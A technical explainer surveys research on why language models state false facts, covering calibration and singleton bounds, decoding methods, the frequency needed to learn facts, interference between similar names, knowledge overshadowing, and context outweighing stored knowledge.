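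A model that gave every plausible reply the same probability would be perfectly calibrated (δ = 0) but useless. Calibration is mainly a property of base models. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so after it. An assistant that has learned to abstain where true text would state a date is miscalibrated in this sense, so the bound does not imply that it must make errors.

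Even base models can be overconfident about people who don't appear in their training text. Zucchet and colleagues tested their model on 16,000 invented people kept out of its training text. As soon as the model began to learn facts about individuals, its loss on these people rose above that of a predictor with no information about individuals. With 800 equally likely birthplaces, for example, such a predictor has a loss of ln 800, about 6.7, and a model can have a higher loss only by giving too much probability to wrong cities. The model was still less confident about these people than about those in its training text.

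### The singleton bound

Combining the judging argument with the Good-Turing estimate gives a bound in terms of something countable. Suppose that each question c has one right answer, chosen at random from a fixed list and independently of all other answers. Let N be the number of training examples, and let sr be the singleton rate, the number of questions answered exactly once in training divided by N. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

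$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c. Take birthdays with a singleton rate of 20 percent and a perfectly calibrated model. With a billion training examples, the minimum error rate is 18.9 percent. With a million it is 7.7 percent, and with ten thousand the formula gives a negative number, so it rules nothing out. For the capitals of countries, which nearly all appear many times, the singleton rate is close to zero and the bound is again empty.

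The bound holds even for a model that answers every singleton correctly, so it does not imply that models get singletons wrong. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes such a model, which is calibrated and memorises every answer in the training text. When the text doesn't answer a question, the model abstains as often as true text would and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate is close to the singleton rate, but all its errors concern facts absent from the training text. The number of singletons only indicates how many absent facts the questions will involve.

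The result also assumes that users ask about topics in the same proportions as the training text discusses them. People who ask a chatbot mainly about obscure relatives would see a higher error rate.

### Whether the bound covers greedy decoding

The error rate in these theorems is how often the model errs under sampling. One can treat greedy decoding as a second model that gives the chosen reply a probability of 1 and all others 0. The main inequality holds for any set of probabilities, so it also holds for this second model, but it is no longer useful there.

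Suppose the training text lacks the birthdays of many people, as it lacks Marwick's, and greedy decoding writes a date for each. The date is right for one person in 365. The single accepted reply has a probability of 1 in the greedy output but only about 0.002 in true text, so δ is 0.998. This nearly cancels the misjudgement term.

| How the program replies | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on errors | Actual error rate |
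|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.350 | 0 | 69.5% | 69.8% |
| Greedy decoding, writes a date | 0.500 | 0.998 | Below zero | 99.7% |
| Greedy decoding, abstains | 0.350 | 0.700 | Below zero | 0% |

The bound is uninformative in both greedy cases, although one program is almost always wrong and the other never is. A low singleton rate or a low bound therefore does not show that greedy output is reliable, and a high one does not prove that it contains errors.

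A companion theorem in the same papers covers greedy decoding better. It applies when each question has exactly one valid reply and abstention is not an option. If there are at least C possible replies to each question, then for some choice of threshold

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$$

The bound has no δ term, so putting all the probability on one reply does not weaken it. For birthdays absent from the training text, C, the number of possible replies, is 365. No judge can tell correct dates from incorrect ones better than chance on average, so err_iiv is one half. The bound is then 364/365, or 99.7 percent, which is exactly the error rate of greedy decoding when it must give a date.

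The training text contains nothing about these answers, so the finished model would be the same whatever they were. The proof in the supplement relies on this fact. It is as if the birthdays were drawn at random after the model was trained. Greedy decoding, sampling and any other way of choosing a date from the model's probabilities therefore have the same 1-in-365 chance of being right. If the program must not use outside sources, it can avoid the error only by abstaining.

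The decoding method can still matter for facts that appear rarely in the training text. If a single mention of Marwick's birthday has made the right date the most probable, even at 5 percent, greedy decoding over whole dates will choose it.

### Experiments that vary the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the predicted relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. The facts were film records from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated the records a random number of times and varied the distribution of repeats to change the share of singletons. They trained each model on 10,000 records, then randomly sampled 10,000 records from it. As the singleton share rose from 0 to 100 percent, the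 share of false records rose from about 0 to about 50 percent.

A model trained only on singletons produced false records only half the time. This is compatible with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose with the singleton share. Miao and Kearns found that the exact numbers varied with model type and size, so they treat the theory as predicting only the direction of the effect.

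They then held the singleton rate fixed and made the models less calibrated by counting some training records twice. With 5,000 training records, counting 312 of them twice halved the share of false output in some cases. This shifted probability towards training records and away from new combinations, most of which were false.

The same method gave mixed results in four small transformer models, two T5 and two GPT-2, trained further on 10,000 invented biographies. For the smallest T5 model, with a singleton rate of 28 percent, repeating 5 percent of the biographies ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40 percent. In the GPT-2 models, which generate text from left to right as current chatbots do, late repetition increased hallucination, while repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8 to 10 percent.

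These hallucination rates come from text that the models wrote freely. Miao and Kearns also ran a test closer to greedy decoding, which checked whether a model's most likely completion of a prompt such as "[Name]'s birthday is" was correct. After the late repetition, the small T5 model's error rate on this test stayed about the same, while its hallucination rate fell sharply. Without the repetition, its error rate continued to decline slowly, but its hallucination rate remained high. The 40 percent reduction in hallucination is therefore not evidence that greedy answers improved.

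### How often a fact must appear

The memorising model in the supplement learns a fact from a single exposure. Real models usually need many more, so they also make errors on many facts that appear in the training text.

Using greedy decoding, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) found early evidence that models answer questions less accurately when the relevant facts are rare in their training text. For *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, they searched the training text of several models for documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. On TriviaQA's trivia questions, the accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25 percent with about ten such documents to more than 55 percent with about 10,000. In a sample of 300 documents they checked by hand,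 only 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question, so on average only three or four of every ten documents supplied the answer.

On another set, Natural Questions, human annotators who could read the relevant passage did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so the rare questions were not simply harder. To test for cause and effect, Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a selection of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on the rare ones, most of which the first model had already got wrong.

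In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built a set of questions called PopQA from entries in the database Wikidata. They used the popularity of a question's subject to estimate how often people discuss it on the web. Kandpal and colleagues report that this simpler measure also correlated strongly with accuracy. It is less reliable for rare facts, because text can mention a person often without ever giving their birthday. In Kandpal and colleagues' data, the number of mentions of the subject alone did not predict accuracy when the subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents.

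*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, across languages, and that this link appears early in training and then strengthens. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) measures recall as a gradual function of how many times a model has encountered a fact, using models trained on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia. It argues against looking for a single point at which a model has learned a fact.

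The number of exposures a model needs to learn a fact depends heavily on the setting. The training settings in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments imply that a model trained on about 25 biographies of each person recalled 98 percent of their details. In another run, a small group of "celebrities" appeared eight times as often as everyone else. The others each appeared in about 11 biographies, and the model recalled about half of their details. The training text was all biographies, which makes the task easier.

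*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted invented facts into the training text of models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Allen-Zhu and Li, whose dataset of biographies Zucchet and colleagues adapted, found nearly perfect recall at 1,000 exposures. These results indicate that small models need far more than one mention to learn a fact. They do not show how many mentions a leading model needs, because all of the models tested are tiny by current standards.

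Adding rare facts later is hard. When Zucchet and colleagues continued training the model on people it had never seen, it quickly lost much of what it had learned about the original people, well before it learned much about the new ones. Further training on rare people from the original text worked better, raising recall of their details from about 50 to nearly 70 percent.

Larger models recall more rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models that matching human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents would take more than 10¹⁸ parameters. That estimate assumed that only size would change, but training methods have since changed a great deal. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Gemini 3 Pro answered 71 percent correctly and about 28 percent wrongly. Claude Opus 4.5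 answered only 37 percent correctly, but its error rate was similar, about 30 percent, because it abstained on most of the rest. SimpleQA does not sort its questions by how often the answers appear in training text, so these scores do not show how much recall of the rarest facts has improved. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude that failures on rarely mentioned facts have persisted even as average performance has improved.

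### Fitting a distribution or predicting the next word

Kalai and Vempala argue that any model that fits the distribution of text well would face the same bound, however it produces that text, because training on next tokens is equivalent to training on whole documents. They are responding to the explanation that chatbots invent facts because they write one token at a time, a version of which they attribute to a 2023 paper by Muru Zhang and colleagues. According to this explanation, a model may begin with "Adam Kalai was born on" and then have no truthful way to finish. Kalai and Vempala allow that the limited computation available to a transformer at each step may cause further errors.

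Their reply is sound for training, but it doesn't settle the question for greedy decoding. Choosing word by word made the birthday errors more frequent even though the model was unchanged. The wrong dates have so much total probability because the model fits the distribution, but how often the user sees one depends on the decoding rule.

Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the stronger claim, made by other writers, that every language model must hallucinate. Their program has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and it says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of language. Kalavasis and colleagues, and separately Kleinberg and Mullainathan, have proved that for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or, like this program, fail to produce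 the full range of valid output.

Kalai and Vempala list weaknesses in their account. Real facts overlap. For example, a record that someone ate lunch at a restaurant on Tuesday also implies that they have been there. Real documents contain many facts, which could make errors less common than the theory predicts. Rarity also doesn't explain some well-known errors. Chatbots have often invented references to books and articles, but published works tend to appear repeatedly, in other papers, on authors' websites and in library indexes, so their singleton rate should be low.

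Kalai and colleagues argue that a model can make errors even on material that appears often in its training text if it represents that material poorly. Their simplest example is a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", it uses only the words "out of", so it makes the same prediction for both. It therefore cannot distinguish when "her mind" or "his mind" is correct, and must be wrong at least half the time across the two prompts, under both greedy decoding and sampling, no matter how often both sentences appear in the training text. Modern models use the whole sentence, but Kalai and Vempala suspect a similar limit with references, because the network must store a vast number of facts of many kinds in its parameters and may fail to keep even frequently mentioned titles distinct.

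## How similar internal representations mix up facts

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", answered "Kaplan". The author was Yi Tay. Jared Kaplan had written a different and much better known paper on scaling laws, so the wrong answer was a real fact about something similar, unlike an invented birthday. One explanation is that a model represents similar names and titles by similar lists of numbers, so a question about one also brings up what the model stored for the other.

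### From a name to a hidden state

In the strict sense, an embedding belongs to a single token and is the same in every sentence. The token "Elon" has the same embedding in "Elon Musk" and in "Elon Ganor", the name of a far less famous entrepreneur. A name of several tokens has no input embedding of its own, although popular accounts often say that a model confuses two names because their embeddings are close together. The model has to build a representation of the name in the layers above. Each position can use only itself and earlier positions, so the whole name is first available at its last token. After a few layers, the hidden state there can differ greatly between Musk and Ganor.

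"Embedding" can also mean a vector for a whole sentence. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that a false answer in the right technical style has a vector close to the true answer's, because shared wording accounts for most of the vector. This makes the error hard to detect by comparing the two vectors, but it does not explain why a model would produce it.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) summarises an account by Mor Geva and colleagues in which a model recalls a fact in three steps. Given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the early layers add information about Obama to the hidden states of his name. Attention in the middle layers then carries some of it to the final "of". The upper layers pick out the requested attribute, which gives "Honolulu" a high logit. The components responsible vary between models. *Do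 All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen models, early attention layers contribute more than feed-forward layers at the last token of the name.

### Why similar names get similar vectors

The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Training tends to raise this cosine for names that appear in similar contexts. Sentences about Scottish botanists, for example, continue in similar ways, and because logits depend on the direction of the hidden state, similar hidden states give similar predictions. A model can therefore improve its predictions for many botanists at once by representing them alike. This also helps when the model encounters a new botanist, because it can at least predict a Scottish town.

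Representations also overlap because space is limited. A hidden state with 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Networks appear to use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that superposition causes interference, in which one feature partly activates another.

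Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so any two features overlap little by chance. But *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) argues that much of the overlap in language models follows meaning. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) illustrates this with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors overlap with one another, as do heads and tails, but the two groups do not interfere. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) found that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that the interference helps, which produces clusters of related meanings.

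### Two botanists in one memory

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that one web page in the training text does give Edda Marwick's birthplace as Peebles. Many other pages report that Isobel Tarn, a famous botanist who is also invented, came from Kelso. An associative memory stores each fact as a pair of vectors, a key k for the person and an output vector u for the town, and adds the pairs together in one matrix:

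$$W = 10\,u_{\text{Kelso}}\,k_{\text{Tarn}}^{\top} + 1\,u_{\text{Peebles}}\,k_{\text{Marwick}}^{\top}$$

The numbers 10 and 1 are the strengths of the two facts. All vectors have length one, the two output vectors are perpendicular, and the two keys have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Asked about Marwick, the memory multiplies W by her key and compares the result with each town's output vector:

$$z_{\text{Kelso}} = 10 \times 0.8 = 8, \qquad z_{\text{Peebles}} = 1 \times 1 = 1$$

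Greedy decoding returns Kelso every time. Sampling at temperature 1 hardly helps, because with a logit gap of 7 it picks Peebles only about once in 1,100 attempts. Kelso's probability is 0.999, compared with 0.36 in the earlier version of the example, where it also led but the training text held nothing about Marwick. Questions about Tarn still get the right answer, with a logit of 10 against 0.8.

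If the similarity is c, Kelso scores 10c and Peebles scores 1, so Peebles wins only if c is below 0.1. In general, the limit is the weaker strength divided by the stronger one. Repetition would also solve the problem by raising Peebles's strength. At a similarity of 0.8, Peebles wins once its strength exceeds 8.

In this memory, neither rarity nor similarity alone makes greedy decoding wrong. With perpendicular keys, Marwick's fact scores 1 and Tarn's scores 0, however famous Tarn is. With equal strengths of 1, the scores are 1 and 0.8, so greedy decoding is always right, while sampling is right only 55 percent of the time. Several obscure people can have the same effect as one famous person. For example, five obscure botanists from Kelso, each with a strength of 1 and a similarity of 0.8 to Marwick, would together give Kelso a score of 4.

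A real network could avoid this mistake. The two keys point in different directions, so a different matrix could return the right town for both people by cancelling Kelso's score for Marwick's key. Training adjusts the weights towards such a matrix whenever the model predicts "Kelso" and the text says "Peebles", but a single mention produces only one small adjustment.

Researchers have studied memories of this kind since the 1970s. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) evaluates them by whether each key scores its own partner highest, which greedy decoding also requires. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reviews work that applied associative memory to language models. In 2021 Geva and colleagues interpreted feed-forward layers as stores of keys and values. In 2022 Meng and colleagues intervened in the computations of trained models and found that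 the middle feed-forward layers were the main store of links between subjects and attributes.

Later theory treats a transformer's weight matrices as sums of pairs, like W. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) notes that in this setting, interference between stored facts depends on both token frequency and the correlation between embeddings. But random overlapping vectors also let a memory store nearly as many facts as it has parameters, which strictly perpendicular vectors do not, according to *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026).

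### When one fact overshadows another

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe prompts in which a common element suppresses a rarer one that should change the answer. If A is the common element and B the rarer one, A overshadows B when removing B hardly changes the model's probabilities:

$$p(y \mid A, B) \approx p(y \mid A)$$

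When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, OLMo-7B, an open model with public training text, included two men in its answer, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. When asked who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, it named Albert Einstein. The training text had more affirmative mentions of this kind than negated ones, 11,365 against 7,265, but this is only a correlation because the test did not vary the counts.

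To test for cause and effect, researchers fine-tuned (further trained) several models on invented facts. A popular group of examples shared most of its wording with a rarer group but had different answers. The relative hallucination rate is how often a model gives the popular answer to the rare question, divided by how often it gives that answer to the popular question, where it is correct. For questions about when an event happened, Llama-2-7B's rate rose from 45.7 to 70.5 percent as the ratio of popular to rare examples increased from 10 to 1 to 100 to 1. On random sequences of tokens, it rose from 78.5 to 100 percent.

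These experiments show that imbalance in the training data can cause overshadowing. But a ratio doesn't distinguish the effect of a fact being rarer from the effect of its competitor being stronger.

The 2025 paper offers a better test of similarity because Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on random token sequences and varied one factor at a time. One factor was relative length, L, which is the length of the prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes the rare question from the popular one. In their example, a model given "A famous singer in North Korea is" answers "Kim Jong Un". Only the word "singer" distinguishes this prompt from one about other famous people there, so L is 7.

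With the ratio of popular to rare examples fixed, the hallucination rate rose in line with the logarithm of L:

$$R(L) = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_c}$$

where β and L_c are constants fitted to the data. The rate followed the same kind of curve for the ratio itself and for model size. Curves fitted to the models trained from scratch predicted the rates of fine-tuned models with an average relative error of 8 percent.

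Rarity does not easily explain the result for length, because the share of rare examples did not change. The result fits the associative memory explanation, in which prompts that share more wording would have more similar keys. However, the experiment changed the text and did not measure hidden states, so a weaker response to a short distinguishing phrase could also explain the result. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) traces overshadowing to competing pathways through attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer.

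Larger models did worse in these tests. On the questions about event times, the much smaller Pythia-410M reached only 26.3 percent at 100 to 1. The overshadowing tests pair a rare fact with a popular one in almost the same words, unlike the ordinary trivia questions on which larger models recall more rare facts. A larger model may gain more from learning the pattern that most of the paired prompts share, and so miss the exception.

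### Words that often appear together

Interference can also come from a different fact about the same person. Barack Obama's name often appears with Chicago, so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". In the toy memory, the key for a question includes both the name and the relation, and two questions about Obama have similar keys because they share the name.

In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) looked for such errors in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and in three smaller models. They counted how often pairs of words appeared in the same document of the Pile, the models' training text. GPT-J gave London as the birthplace of Tim Mitchell, who was born in Detroit. His name appeared with London in 246 documents and with Detroit in 19.

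In 38 percent of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right one did. This share fell from 95 percent where the right answer appeared with the subject least often to zero where it did so most often. Part of this trend would occur even if the model ignored the counts, because when the right answer rarely appears with the subject, almost any other plausible word appears with it more often. The model may also answer London because it is a common birthplace and a common word. The figures therefore show a correlation between co-occurrence and errors, but not how many errors co-occurrence caused.

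Co-occurrence helps models learn facts. Choosing the word that appeared most often with the subject, from a list of suitable answers for that type of question, gave the right answer about 60 percent of the time, which matched GPT-J. *Rewriting History* (2025) tested the effect by replacing training documents and retraining a model from a saved checkpoint. Adding documents that mentioned both the subject and the right answer improved accuracy in every case. This is causal evidence that co-occurrence promotes learning, but not that co-occurrence with a wrong word produces the wrong answer. Zhang, Li and Wu argue in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that models fine-tuned on a small amount of text tend to learn which words occur together instead of the fact that connects them.

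### What hidden states look like when the answer is wrong

If a common pattern in a question outweighs the name, less information may flow from the name to the position where the answer begins. Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, studied this flow in Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using more than 40,000 prompts. They treated a question as a set of constraints, such as a film's director and an award it had won, and measured how much attention contributed from the constraint tokens to the final position. Answers tended to be more accurate when this contribution was larger.

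Popularity may account for some of this correlation. The models were more accurate about famous basketball players, and attention alone predicted a player's popularity with a rank correlation of at least 0.65.

Cheang and colleagues ran 12,293 factual prompts through Llama-3-8B under greedy decoding and got 3,506 correct answers. For each error, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, meaning that the model had relied on information about the subject. An example would be giving "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace. They called the other errors unassociated.

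| Popularity of the subject | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors made up only 16 percent of all errors, but they were much more common for famous subjects, so a lack of text about the subject is a poor explanation for them. In these cases, information flowed from the name as strongly as it did for correct answers, contrary to the pattern Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported. Blocking attention shows that the answer depended on the name, but not that a similar name or fact caused the error.

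In the early layers, the final-position hidden states for different prompts had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 within every group. By layer 25, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but only to about 0.5 among unassociated errors. When a model has little information about a name, the shared wording of the prompt dominates the final hidden state, so prompts about different people produce similar hidden states. In that case, the similarity results from missing information about the subject and is not a separate cause of error.

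Classifiers had trouble telling associated errors from correct answers because the two looked so similar. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random error as more suspect than a random correct answer, so guessing scores 0.5. Classifiers trained on hidden states or attention scored 0.91 to 0.93 for unassociated errors, but only 0.58 to 0.69 for associated ones. Using the probability of the answer scored 0.49 for associated errors, about the same as guessing. We would expect this from the toy memory, which gives Kelso a probability of 99.9 percent.

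Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, measured how far the final hidden state would have to move before another token took the lead. If token a has the highest logit, the distance to the boundary with token b is approximately

$$\frac{|(w_a-w_b)^{\top}h+(b_a-b_b)|}{\lVert w_a-w_b\rVert}$$

When a small Llama model answered common-sense questions under greedy decoding, the distance tended to be smaller for wrong answers (AUROC 0.69). The distance measures how closely the tokens competed, but not what caused the competition. It would also miss an error like Kelso, where the wrong token is far ahead.

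*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) links an error more directly to a similar name. When a prompt described Elon Ganor, concepts related to Elon Musk dominated the model's final layer. Across test examples, hallucination rates were lower when the representation scored higher on a measure of how well it matched the prompt (correlation of −0.86). The paper did not test whether changing the representation would remove the error.

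### Changing how similar the names are

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, varied how similar names were while keeping the number of facts the same. They taught the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 which countries a set of invented places were in. Then they tested it on real places it had known that were not in the new training data. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

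Some invented names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". In two intermediate sets, identifier tokens replaced one or two pieces of the combined names. Each set contained 10,000 facts. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers measured how similar the invented names were to real cities in the last layer.

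| Invented names | Cosine similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on known places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Combined names, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Combined names, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Combined names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million new facts, accuracy fell by 39 points for combined names and by no more than 4 for random identifiers. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so a lack of capacity alone does not explain the drop. Using invented countries or random identifiers as the answers made little difference, which suggests that the names caused it.

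An associative memory explains the pattern. A training step on a new fact with key k_new and answer a changes the matrix by η(u_a − ū)k_newᵀ, where η is the step size and ū is the average output vector, weighted by the model's current probabilities. For an older fact with key k_old, the score of any answer y therefore changes by

$$\eta\,\big(u_y^{\top}(u_a-\bar u)\big)\,\big(k_{\text{new}}^{\top}k_{\text{old}}\big)$$

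The last factor is how similar the keys for Bergadena and Milan are. When they are similar, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan. If this happens often enough, Greece scores higher than Italy for Milan, and greedy decoding switches to the wrong country.

This experiment is the clearest causal evidence that name similarity matters separately from rarity, because every set had the same number of new facts and the same training procedure. But the names more similar to real cities also shared more tokens with them, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of shared input embeddings from that of similar hidden states in later layers. It also concerns facts lost during fine-tuning, and pretraining might work differently.

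The cosines in the table cannot be used directly in the toy memory either. Even random identifiers had a similarity of 0.45 to real cities, far above the toy's limit of 0.1, yet they did little harm. A trained network's hidden states are similar in many ways regardless of the name, and later layers can evidently ignore some of that similarity.

The keys in the toy memory stay fixed, but in Qwen the hidden states of known places moved during training. At a middle layer, their average change in direction, measured as one minus the cosine, reached about 11 percent with combined names but levelled off at 5 percent with random identifiers. The known and new places moved apart, and the known places also shifted relative to one another. Interference can therefore damage the key for Milan as well as add to the score of a wrong country.

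In a separate experiment with real facts, Kaplan and colleagues compared facts the model recalled under every prompt they tried with facts it recalled under only some. After the model learned new facts, accuracy fell by about 13 points for the first group and 21 for the second. This fits the memory account, in which interference more easily overturns a fact that has only a small lead over its competitors. Facts that appear rarely in the training text may often have small leads, but the researchers did not count how often each fact appeared.

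## How the surrounding text can outweigh the evidence

In the toy memory, a stronger fact about a similar botanist outweighed the fact about Marwick's birthplace. A general expectation that involves no other person can also outweigh a fact. Suppose an invented English engraver, Silas Orrell, was born in Ludlow, a small town in Shropshire, and a user types "The English engraver Silas Orrell was born in". The grammar calls for a place or a date. Biographies usually name a town here, and the word "English" makes English towns more likely. A model can predict "London" from these clues without using the engraver's name.

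### Prior and evidence

Let s be the surrounding text, f the specific fact that the sentence is about Orrell, and y a possible next token. The log-probability of y then splits into two terms:

$$\log p(y \mid f, s) = \log p(y \mid s) + \log \frac{p(y \mid f, s)}{p(y \mid s)}$$

The first term is the prior, which reflects how well y suits the genre, grammar and topic. The second is the information that the fact adds about y. Without the logarithms, the fact multiplies the prior by a factor that is above 1 if the fact makes y more likely and below 1 if it makes y less likely. The equation holds for any set of probabilities, so it doesn't imply that a network computes the two terms separately.

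Here is the Orrell prompt with invented numbers:

| Token | Prior | Factor from the fact | Final probability | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.16 | −1.61 − 0.22 = −1.83 |
| Ludlow | 0.001 | 100 | 0.10 | −6.91 + 4.61 = −2.30 |

The name makes "Ludlow" a hundred times more likely and "London" slightly less likely, so it favours Ludlow over London by 125 to 1. The prior favours London by 200 to 1, which leaves London with a probability of 0.16 and Ludlow with 0.10. Other tokens share the remaining 0.74, and none has more than 0.16, so greedy decoding writes "London". For it to write "Ludlow" instead, the name would have to multiply Ludlow's prior by more than 160.

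If these probabilities are accurate, "London" is the best available guess, although it is wrong 84 percent of the time. But they may be inaccurate. If the training text contains a page that gives Orrell's birthplace, a reader who remembered it would raise Ludlow's probability almost a thousandfold, to nearly 1, and lower London's to nearly zero. In that case, the model's increase of only a hundredfold means that it learned, or used, only part of the evidence on the page.

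Ranking tokens by the factor alone would select Ludlow. Holtzman and colleagues' correction for multiple-choice tests works roughly this way, but the approach is risky over a whole vocabulary. A hamlet whose probability rose from one in a million to one in a thousand would have a factor of 1,000 and rank above Ludlow, despite being a hundred times less probable. Some decoding methods, such as context-aware decoding, therefore only adjust the balance between the two terms.

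The wording of a prompt can also change the answer without changing the model's knowledge of Orrell. If the user types "was born in the Shropshire town of", London's prior falls to almost nothing and Ludlow's rises, because Shropshire has few towns. Greedy decoding could then produce "Ludlow" even if the name provided weaker evidence for it.

### Copying from the prompt and recalling from memory

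Besides setting a general expectation, a prompt can supply the word that the model writes next. Some attention heads, called induction heads, continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, these heads raise the logit of B.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, tested this copying against stored knowledge. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Copying favours "Google" over the stored answer, "Apple". GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, ranked the false word above the true one in 96 percent of 10,000 prompts. Pythia-6.9B, a larger open model, did so in about 70 percent.

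Multiplying each component's output by the output vectors of the two words shows how much the component adds to each word's logit, and so where in the network the words compete. In GPT-2, the first feed-forward layer raised the true word's logit from 0.9 to 1.93 at the position of the product's name. The false word's logit was highest at the position of the false word itself. Attention layers in the second half of the network then moved information about both words to the last position, and they contributed more to the false word's lead than the feed-forward layers did.

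Two of GPT-2's 144 heads accounted for about 70 percent of the total contribution in favour of the true word, "Apple". Both attended mainly to "Google", as the copying heads did, but they lowered the logit of "Google" rather than raising the logit of "Apple".

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the study in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* and found a flaw in its data. Without the false statement in the prompt, GPT-2 ranked the true word first for only 5,179 of the 10,000 facts, so in nearly half the prompts there was little correct recall to compete with copying. After they removed the facts GPT-2 did not know, it still copied the false word about 95 percent of the time. The evidence for recall at the product's name was also weaker than it had seemed, because more than half of the prompts were about cars or electronics, where the name often contains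 the answer, as in "Nintendo DS Lite".

Much of the copying depended on the exact repetition. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the second sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 gave the true answer in 49.8 percent of cases instead of 5 percent. Replacing "Redefine" with "Fact Check" reduced true answers to 3.4 percent, the opposite of what a user would want. The researchers suggest that the phrase often opens articles that go on to support a claim. "Redefine" arguably tells the model to accept the new statement, so these percentages measure how often the model followed its training knowledge over the prompt and are not error rates.

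Copying can occur even without a repeated pattern. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave five models prompts such as "Greece is located on the continent of", preceded by a short distraction. After "Japan is in Asia", the logit of "Asia" rose. When the distraction was a single random word, such as "Promotion", its logit rose too. They call this effect contextual entrainment. A false distraction, such as "Japan is in Africa", raised the logit of its final word more than a true one did.

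Entrainment often raised the probability of the distracting word by a factor of 10 to 100, but that probability usually started between 0.00001 and 0.001. Even a 100-fold rise from 0.001 reaches only about 0.1, so entrainment will seldom change the greedy answer when the right token has a clear lead, though it can when several tokens are close. Entrainment can also improve the answer. Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football", but when a sentence about Russian being the main language in Russia came first, its top candidates included "Spanish".

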